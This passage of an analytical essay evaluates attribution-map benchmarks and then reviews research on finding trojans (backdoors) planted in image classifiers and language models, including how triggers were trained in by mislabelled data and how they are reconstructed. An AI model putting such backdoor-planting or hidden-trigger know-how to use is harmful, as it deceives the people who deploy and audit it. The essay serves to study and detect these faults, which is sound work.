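The score is s_a at both s_n = 0 and s_n = 1, so f_null meets the null condition exactly. At half strength, f_null doubles the score. If both strengths rise together from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives f_a a value of 5/3 and f_null a value of −2/3. These add up to the correct total of 1, but the null patch receives a substantial share.

The choice of reference causes a similar problem, because the attribution method has to use the same reference as the patches. Khakzar and colleagues reply that their framework doesn't depend on the choice, since they make each patch null relative to whichever reference they choose, but this is true only of the patches. In the example, a baseline that leaves f_null at half strength has a score of 2 when f_a is present. Moving to the full patch lowers the score by 1, so a method with that baseline would be right to give the patch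 some importance.

This objection is the easiest to answer, because anyone with the network can fade the patch, draw new noise or change the background, and measure the score again. Testing more combinations during the optimisation is harder because, as Khakzar and colleagues acknowledge, every extra patch adds interactions and therefore more terms to balance.

### Disputed axioms

When two patches are each enough to produce the score, a method that defines importance by removal gives both zero, because removing either one leaves the score unchanged. Extremal Perturbation highlights only one of them. Both results are correct under the methods' own definitions. Khakzar and colleagues first say that equal importance "could be" the desirable answer, but their saturation test treats it as the expected one.

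The saturation test is better for describing methods than for ranking them, because the best answer depends on the question. If either of two lesions in a scan is enough for a diagnosis, covering one would not change the diagnosis, and a score of zero for that lesion is correct for somebody asking about the effect of covering it. But somebody who wants to know what evidence the scan contains needs to see both lesions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly points out that debugging, user trust, regulation and scientific discovery call for different criteria.

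*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) also questions class sensitivity, the demand that maps for different classes differ. An ImageNet classifier detects all the important features in an image, and only its last layer combines them into separate class scores. Arras and colleagues therefore find it unsurprising that maps for different classes look alike, and suggest that the demand may be overstated. Their argument explains the similarity well but does little to justify it. If a patch raises one class score and leaves another unchanged, a map that gives the patch the same importance for both classes is wrong about at least one of them.

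The null axiom is harder to object to, since hardly anyone would defend giving importance to something that has no effect. Apart from the complication about single pixels, the null test is the most plausible test of correctness.

### Controlling the data

CLEVR-XAI avoids unfamiliar inputs by testing a network on the kind of image it was trained on. The images are computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, paired with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. A simple question concerns a single object, so the program that generates the scene can mark exactly which pixels belong to that object.

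Arras and colleagues use two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total importance that falls on the object's marked pixels. Rank accuracy is the share of the map's K most important pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels and a map puts 35 of its 50 points of importance there. If 60 of the map's top 100 pixels lie on the object, its mass accuracy is 0.7 and its rank accuracy is 0.6. Neither measure requires the map to cover the whole object, which is sensible because the network may need only part of it.

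The scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the colour channels into one map and reported the best for each method and measure. Users without a ground truth can't tune a method this way.

Complex questions have no single set of relevant objects, so Arras and colleagues provide several alternative masks. The strictest mask for "How many objects are left of the grey cube?" marks only the cube, and broader ones add other objects. But an answer of "two" also depends on the absence of a third object, which no mask of objects can show.

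The main assumption is that the network uses the objects that determine the right answer. *AttributionLab* describes a counterexample. Each training image contained a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and both indicated the class. The network reached 100% accuracy, and still did when tested on the edge objects alone, but it scored 50%, which is chance, on the central objects alone. It had apparently not used the central objects, so an evaluator who marked both as ground truth would have penalised a correct attribution map.

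This shows that the assumption can fail, but not how often. The experiment had two classes with one training image each, so the 50% means one right answer out of two. CLEVR has 70,000 training images with objects in random places, which makes this kind of shortcut much less likely.

In a larger experiment, reported in *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds that gave no information about the class. Three attribution methods placed about 95% of the importance on the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background, or the methods may work badly on transformers, and the benchmark can't show which.

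### Setting the weights by hand

*AttributionLab* removes this uncertainty by building the network as well as the data. In its main test, each image contains four patches of different colours on a dark grey background, and the network classifies each image by the colour with the most pixels. The network's designers set every weight by hand, using only standard layers.

The network first checks whether a colour value x, a whole number from 0 to 255, is greater than a number i:

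G_i(x) = max(0, max(0, x − i) − max(0, x − i − 1))

G_i(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To test whether x equals N, the network subtracts G_N(x) from G_(N−1)(x), which gives 1 only when x equals N. To detect the orange (255, 127, 0), it applies this test to the red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and sets anything negative to zero. An exact match gives 3 − 2 = 1, while a pixel of (255, 127, 1) gives 2 − 2 = 0.

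Later layers add up the matching pixels for each colour, and the counts become the class scores. Every pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, so each has a true importance of 1. Pixels of the other colours lower that probability and have an importance of −1, while background pixels have an importance of 0. Because the network only counts pixels, all pixels of one colour matter equally, which avoids the dispute over saturated features.

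The designers compare a map with this truth using soft versions of precision and recall. If aⱼ is the importance that the map gives to pixel j, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and gⱼ is the true importance, then

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ|

recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|

Suppose the first two of four pixels matter, so g is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the map is (1, 0.2, 0.3, 0). Precision is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, because a fifth of the map's importance is in the wrong place. Recall is 1.2/2 = 0.6, because the map gives the second pixel too little importance. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is about 0.69 here. A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5. These formulas ignore signs, so the designers also compare positive and negative importance separately.

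The network can also simulate the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. Extra channels activate for any colour that is neither a target nor the background, and random connections carry their signals into the counting layers. Pure black, (0, 0, 0), looks almost the same as the background, (20, 20, 20), but it activates the extra channels and disturbs the counts.

| Method | Result |
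|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Finds the relevant pixels but often gives them the wrong sign, so it passes only when signs don't count |
| Integrated Gradients | Passes with the true background as its baseline, but fails with black |
| Occlusion, which covers small squares and records the change in the score | As for Integrated Gradients |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how it divides the image into segments |
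| GradCAM | Passes for positive importance, though blurring lowers its precision |
| Extremal Perturbation | Passes for positive importance, with high recall but low precision |
| IBA | The most accurate of the last three for positive importance |

The Integrated Gradients results are the most useful in practice because black is a common default baseline. In a real network, however, nobody knows the true baseline, so users can't apply the same correction.

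### A real network or an exact answer?

| Approach | Network | What the experimenter knows | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated patches | An ordinary trained one | The measured effect of each whole patch | Do the results hold for photographs? |
| CLEVR-XAI | One trained for the task | Which objects determine the right answer | Does the network use those objects? |
| *AttributionLab* | Hand-built | The role of every pixel | Do the results hold for trained networks? |

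A fault is easier to trace when the correct answer is known exactly. Lee and colleagues built a small classifier in which some inputs add the same amount to every class score and so can't affect the probabilities. They expected DeepLIFT, the method on which DeepSHAP is built, to give these inputs no importance, but the version in a popular software library had an average error of 62.9. The library applied a normalisation step at the wrong point, and when Lee and colleagues corrected this, the error fell to zero. A failure on a generated patch would also have shown that something was wrong, but the cause would have been much harder to find.

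A disadvantage of hand-built networks is that attribution methods may fail on them in ways they don't on trained networks. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on the same tasks as their hand-built ones. On a task where some inputs cancel the effect of others, Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on the trained ones, even though the trained networks had learned the task imperfectly. The hand-built network cancels an input by forcing a hidden unit to zero, which also makes the gradient zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units. The difference was even larger for gradient times input on a task where any one of several inputs is enough, with an error of 3.287 on the hand-built network and 0.066 on the trained ones.

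Researchers who set every weight in a network by hand must still decide what makes a feature important. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built an image classifier this way from logical rules. When either of two features was enough for a classification and both were present, they chose to divide the credit between the two features. They left some other cases out of the test because the ground truth was ambiguous.

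The colour-counting test also has no equivalent of a null patch. Every coloured pixel affects the output, so a method that highlighted everything except the background would get a perfect score if the scoring ignored signs. Generated patches can catch that mistake because they include something conspicuous that doesn't affect the output. They are therefore better for testing whether a method merely highlights whatever the network detects, while hand-built networks are better for checking a method's signs, baselines and code.

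### Do different tests rank methods alike?

Khakzar and colleagues tested six attribution methods that also appear in two tests from *AttributionLab*. The table ranks these six from 1 (best) to 6, by null score on the patches and by F1 on the hand-built networks. The F1 for colour counting covers positive importance only.

| Method | Null patch | Colour counting | Remainder of white pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
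| Extremal Perturbation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| GradCAM | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| IBA | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSHAP | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The null-patch test has a rank correlation of −0.09 with colour counting and −0.77 with the remainder test. The correlation between the two hand-built networks is also negative, at −0.49. With only six methods, correlations of this size could arise by chance, but there is no sign of agreement. Some of the disagreement makes sense, because the remainder test favours methods that pick out single pixels, while the null-patch test allows blurry maps and penalises methods that highlight everything.

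*AttributionLab* also compares its rankings with those from three tests that alter pixels and observe the output. For colour counting, the rank correlations were 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, which removes random groups of pixels. The paper attributes these results to unfamiliar inputs, since the tests replaced pixels with black. This explanation is plausible, and the correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 in a comparison described as free of this effect. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison used a different ground-truth mask and, according to the appendix, the network was still susceptible to unfamiliar colours.

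More recent work on trained networks finds the same kind of disagreement. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that insertion and deletion rankings are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* that the results also depend on the network. They tested 17 kinds of map on detectors of AI-generated photographs, checking whether removing the highlighted regions lowered the detector's score more than removing random ones. No map did better than random with their first detector, which classified 96 of 100 partly AI-edited photographs as real. With an improved detector, 12 of the 17 did better than random. The maps may have failed at first because the detector hardly responded to the edits, so there was little for them to explain.

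A method could also be good at finding regions that affected the score without being good at locating the edit. Occlusion was one of the best methods at finding regions that affected the improved detector's score, but a fixed blob in the centre of the image, which ignores the detector, overlapped the edited areas much better (average precision of 0.462 against 0.256). None of the GradCAM variants beat random maps at finding regions that affected the score, although GradCAM was among the best methods on generated patches. This doesn't contradict the result on generated patches, since the detectors use a vision transformer and the evidence they use may be spread over the whole photograph, but it limits how far that result applies.

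Rankings agree better when the tests share a definition of importance. *XAI-Units* ranked five methods identically on two language models trained to respond to the same trigger word, although on one of the models the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between prompts. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) studies methods that score which parts of a supplied text a language model relied on. Two of its metrics produced similar rankings, while a third changed the order, particularly for two Qwen models. The two similar metrics both tend to favour methods that leave out one piece of text at a time, so their agreement may reflect this shared bias more than independent evidence about which method is right.

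## Finding planted faults with synthesised features

Researchers can avoid disputes over the definition of importance by planting a fault in a network and asking people to find it, because each answer is then right or wrong. A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault trained into a network so that it gives a particular wrong output whenever the input contains a particular trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 12 trojans in a ResNet50. Its triggers are easy to recognise, unlike the invisible ones that most worry security researchers, because the benchmark tests whether a tool helps people name the triggers.

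| Kind of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture inserted into the photograph | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in another texture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

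There are four trojans of each kind. Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph, and the other half work only on photographs of one class. A green star, for example, makes the network label wallets as orangutans, but not other objects. Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by training the network further on ImageNet with a small share of the images mislabelled. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, which would be hard to notice without the original network for comparison.

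### Attribution with the trigger in view

If none of the available images contains the trigger, the trojan never produces a wrong output for an attribution method to explain. Synthesis doesn't need such an image, so it could in principle construct a trigger that nobody has photographed. Casper and colleagues give this as their main argument for preferring synthesis when searching for unknown faults.

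They also tested 16 attribution methods under easier conditions, using 100 images that already contained a patch trigger. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it on both a ResNet50 and an older network, VGG19. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

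The correlation penalises some useful maps. Suppose a patch covers 16 pixels of a 100-pixel image. A map that highlights four pixels, all inside the patch, has a correlation of 0.47. A map that highlights the whole patch and another 16 pixels outside it has a correlation of 0.64. Either map would lead a user to the trigger. Occlusion produces blocky maps, which may explain part of its lead.

The argument about missing data is also much weaker for natural features than for a green star on a wallet. About one training photograph in 1,500 contained a given natural trigger that an object detector could pick out. At the same rate, about 33 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would contain a fork, and the network would classify about ten of them as cicadas. Anyone who looked through the photographs the network misclassified as cicadas might notice the forks without using either kind of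 tool.

### What the synthesis methods optimise

Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two of their own. Several of them optimise a patch, p, to make the network choose the target class, t:

minimise over p: E[ L(f(x with τ(p)), t) ] + λR(p)

Here x is a random photograph, τ(p) is the patch after a random transformation, L is the classification error and R is a regulariser. E is the average over photographs, transformations and positions. For a trojan that works on only one class, the photographs all come from that class.

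The adversarial patch method adjusts the patch's pixels and penalises total variation. Robust feature-level adversaries use an image generator instead. The original version changes the generator's internal activations to produce one effective patch. The new version changes the generator's weights so that many random codes produce effective patches. After a single search, a researcher can quickly sample many patches and compare them.

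The other new method, SNAFUE, replaces synthesised patches with pieces of photographs. It makes patches with the generator, finds photographic patches that produce similar activations in the network, and keeps those that best fool the network. People can describe a piece of a photograph more easily than a synthesised pattern. The photographic patches also help check the synthesised ones, which may fool the network through some hidden detail instead of the object people see in them.

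TABOR, an earlier method for finding trojans, also searches for the part of the image to replace. It changes the photograph x to (1 − m)x + mp, where p is the pattern and m is a mask with values near 1 wherever p should appear. It also penalises large masks. The remaining four methods are ordinary feature visualisation without a photograph. They target either the class score or ten late neurons that strongly affect it, and use either Fourier variables or a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

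### What people could identify

Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and people saw the ten with the best loss. They chose the trigger from eight options of similar colour or meaning, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The columns for each kind of trojan are averages of the published scores.

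| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, late neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, class score | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, late neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, class score | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator, activations changed | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Generator, weights changed | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
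| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People scored below 50% overall with every method. The combination did better than the best single method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between the kinds of trojan. With the best methods, people identified most of the natural features and about half of the patches, but their answers on styles were close to chance.

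The methods also succeeded on different trojans. Changing the generator's activations let 98% of people identify the fork, while changing its weights let only 1% do so, although changing the weights worked slightly better on the sandwich. For each of the eight patch and natural-feature trojans, at least one method scored 69% or more, and the best scores average 89%. People who saw all the images together scored 70%, because they could not tell which images to trust.

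With the same network and target, feature visualisation of the class score did three times as well with a CPPN as with Fourier variables, so the choice of variables had a large effect on whether people could find the fault. The Fourier score may partly reflect default settings, since settings tuned for GoogLeNet worked badly on other networks in earlier experiments. A trojan also gives the class score two kinds of peak, one for the real class and one for the trigger, and a search may find only the class. This might explain why 97% of people identified the smiley from the CPPN images but only 1% identified the strawberry.

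When Casper and colleagues added the real patch triggers to SNAFUE's collection, SNAFUE ranked the correct trigger in its top ten for only two of the four trojans, so missing photographs do not explain all of its failures.

#### Forced choices and styles

TABOR has the highest style score, 27%, but its images look essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others. In 47 of the 108 pairings of a single method with a trojan, people scored below 12.5%, so unhelpful images also often drew them towards a wrong option. Adding "none of these" as an option would have reduced both problems.

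Most of the methods make a patch, which can't redraw a whole photograph in another texture, so they may have been unable to reproduce the style triggers. Casper and colleagues let TABOR change the entire image for these trojans, but that didn't produce recognisable styles either.

They also tried using CLIP to answer the questions in place of people. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was highest (21%) for the Fourier images of the class score, which were among the least useful to people, and lowest (6%) for the generator method that helped people most. An automatic judge that closely matches people's answers about ordinary units may therefore not match them on this task.

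### The SaTML competition

Casper and colleagues then invited other researchers to beat the 49% in a contest that was part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The contest ended in March 2024. A second challenge was to identify four secret natural-feature trojans in the same network by any means. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the ranking.

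| Entry | Approach | Place | Secret trojans found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, RFLA-Gen2 | Changes a generator's weights, as in the benchmark, but avoids patches that resemble the target class | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues, FEUD | Optimises a patch, captions it, then redraws it with a diffusion model | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Ranks words by their effect on the class score | 3 | 4 of 4 |
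| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Visualises the class with weak constraints and a diversity term | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen, SNAFUE | Searches photographic patches | – | 1 of 4 |

The winning entry set a new record, above 49%. The entrants knew the 12 triggers in the main contest, so they could tell when their images were improving. The secret trojans, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, were a fairer test in this respect. Four of the five entries found even the chair, which worked on only 17.6% of photographs.

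Both entries that found all four compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs turns a word into a direction v in the network's activation space and computes

score = v · ∇f(z)

where z is the list of activations in a layer and f is the class score. If "spoon" scored 0.6 for "lawn mower" in the trojaned network and 0.1 in the clean one, the difference of 0.5 would move "spoon" up the list of suspects. The winning entry used differences between the two networks' predictions to choose among its patches. Somebody inspecting a network from an outside supplier may have no clean copy, and these results don't show how well either method would do without one.

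TextCAVs can look for a trigger that is missing from the data without synthesising anything, because it needs a list of words instead of images. *TextCAVs* (2024) presents the secret trojans as an example of interactive debugging, in which a person tests new words as they think of them, but the method can't find a trigger that nobody thinks to name.

Three entries tried to stop features of the real class from hiding the trigger. The two highest-placed entries penalised patches that looked like the target class. Tagade and Rumbelow stopped maximising the raw class score because strong natural features obscured the trojans. They instead rewarded activations that pointed in the right direction, but report that the problem persisted. Their weak constraints may also have been a disadvantage in a contest about recognisable objects. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* had predicted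 that strongly regularised methods would do well for this reason. The benchmark therefore favours methods that draw familiar objects, and these methods might miss a fault with an unfamiliar trigger.

The style triggers remained unsolved. The captions that Moore and Shriver published for FEUD include "a green star shaped object" for a patch trigger, and the caption for the fork trigger described a fork on a plate. But the caption for the jaguar style described a dog in the grass, and the one for elephant skin described a plate of food. The target classes for these two styles were a dog breed and ice cream, respectively, so the search may have drifted towards the target class in both cases. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques can't interpret style triggers, that the triggers are too hard for untrained people to recognise, or both.

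### Reconstructing triggers in newer models

A search can find an input that produces the target output but isn't the planted trigger. Even networks with no planted trigger have adversarial patches for many classes, and language models often have many prompts that lead to the same text. TDC 2023, a contest in finding trojans in language models, therefore scored entrants separately on how well they recovered the original triggers (recall) and how well their strings produced the target text (REASR).

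*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that none of the earlier methods it reviews had been shown to recover the true trigger. It also points out that a search for the trigger has to exclude words that naturally lead to the target. If the target is a positive film review, for example, "wonderful" would raise its probability in a clean model too.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) tests whether methods can recover the actual trigger in Qwen3 and Flan-T5 language models, using a one-token trigger and the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". Its own method did best by far. Several older methods recovered the single token in some settings but not in others, and the gap between them and the paper's method was largest on the phrase. For one Qwen3 model, a rival method, MM, scored 10 out of 10 on the single token but only 5 and 8 out of 30 on the phrase (apparently three tokens in each of ten models). Longer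 triggers are probably harder to recover because, as with words made of two tokens, one correct token may have little effect without the others.

Some researchers reconstruct triggers to repair a model rather than to explain it to people. *InverTune* (2025) optimises a mask and a pattern for models like CLIP, then uses the result to locate and correct the affected components. The search usually converges within a few hundred steps. According to the paper, the mask and pattern can also reproduce changes spread over the whole image, so the style trojans would be a good test of the method. A reconstruction used for repair may not need to be recognisable, as long as it activates the same components as the real trigger.

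*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead trains a language model to report its own trigger. The model receives an explanation of backdoors and a request it should refuse, then proposes triggers that might make it comply. These proposals are guesses until someone tests them on the model. Competitions have also moved towards language models. UNIST, a Korean university, reports that its researchers came second in a 2026 SaTML challenge on detecting and mitigating hidden triggers in language models. Saerom Park, one of the team's leaders, had also worked on the winning entry in 2024.

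### Are natural faults like planted ones?

Training tends to make the link between a trojan's trigger and its output unusually strong. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans may therefore be much easier to find than real faults. But their results suggest that the strength of this link isn't all that matters. The natural-feature triggers worked less than half as often as the style triggers, but people identified them far more often. A fault may be easier to find when it involves one familiar object, even if the link is weak.

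The appendix gives some evidence of faults that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18 and found, for example, that adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope could make the network misclassify it as "carton". They then searched for photographic patches that would make the network mix up 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Of the 50,000 patches of unrelated objects they selected, 6.9% worked at least half the time. The figure was not much higher, at 10.4%, for patches cut from photographs of the target class itself.

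Casper and colleagues also tested unrelated classes, looking for patches that would make the network mistake clothing for vehicles or traffic signs, as a stand-in for a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian. But here only one of 1,000 photographic patches worked at least half the time, although the synthesised patches they were meant to resemble usually did. Planted patches worked at least 92% of the time, even between unrelated classes. The synthesised patches had exposed a real weakness, but pieces of photographs that resembled them to the network mostly didn't have the same effect. Someone who described a synthesised patch by the object it seemed to show could easily have misdescribed the fault.

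The benchmark also leaves out much of the work of finding an unknown fault. Each method was given the target class, and people knew that one of the eight options was correct. An auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have 1,000 possible target classes to search, or 999,000 pairs of source and target classes if the fault affected only one class of photograph. Every search would return an image, whether or not there was a fault. The survey didn't include classes without a trojan, so it doesn't show how often people would see a fault where there was none.

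Success on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method will find natural faults, especially if it relied on a clean network for comparison. Failure should be stronger evidence that it won't, because a method that misses a strong fault will probably miss a weaker one of the same kind. Casper and colleagues are more cautious, since there were only 12 trojans and the design of the questions may have affected the answers. Their caution is reasonable for small differences between methods, but harder to apply to the style trojans, which nine methods and four competition entries failed to make reliably recognisable. That failure is good reason to doubt a result that shows no fault when the possible fault is a texture or a change to the whole image, though it doesn't show that the methods are useless for faults involving objects.
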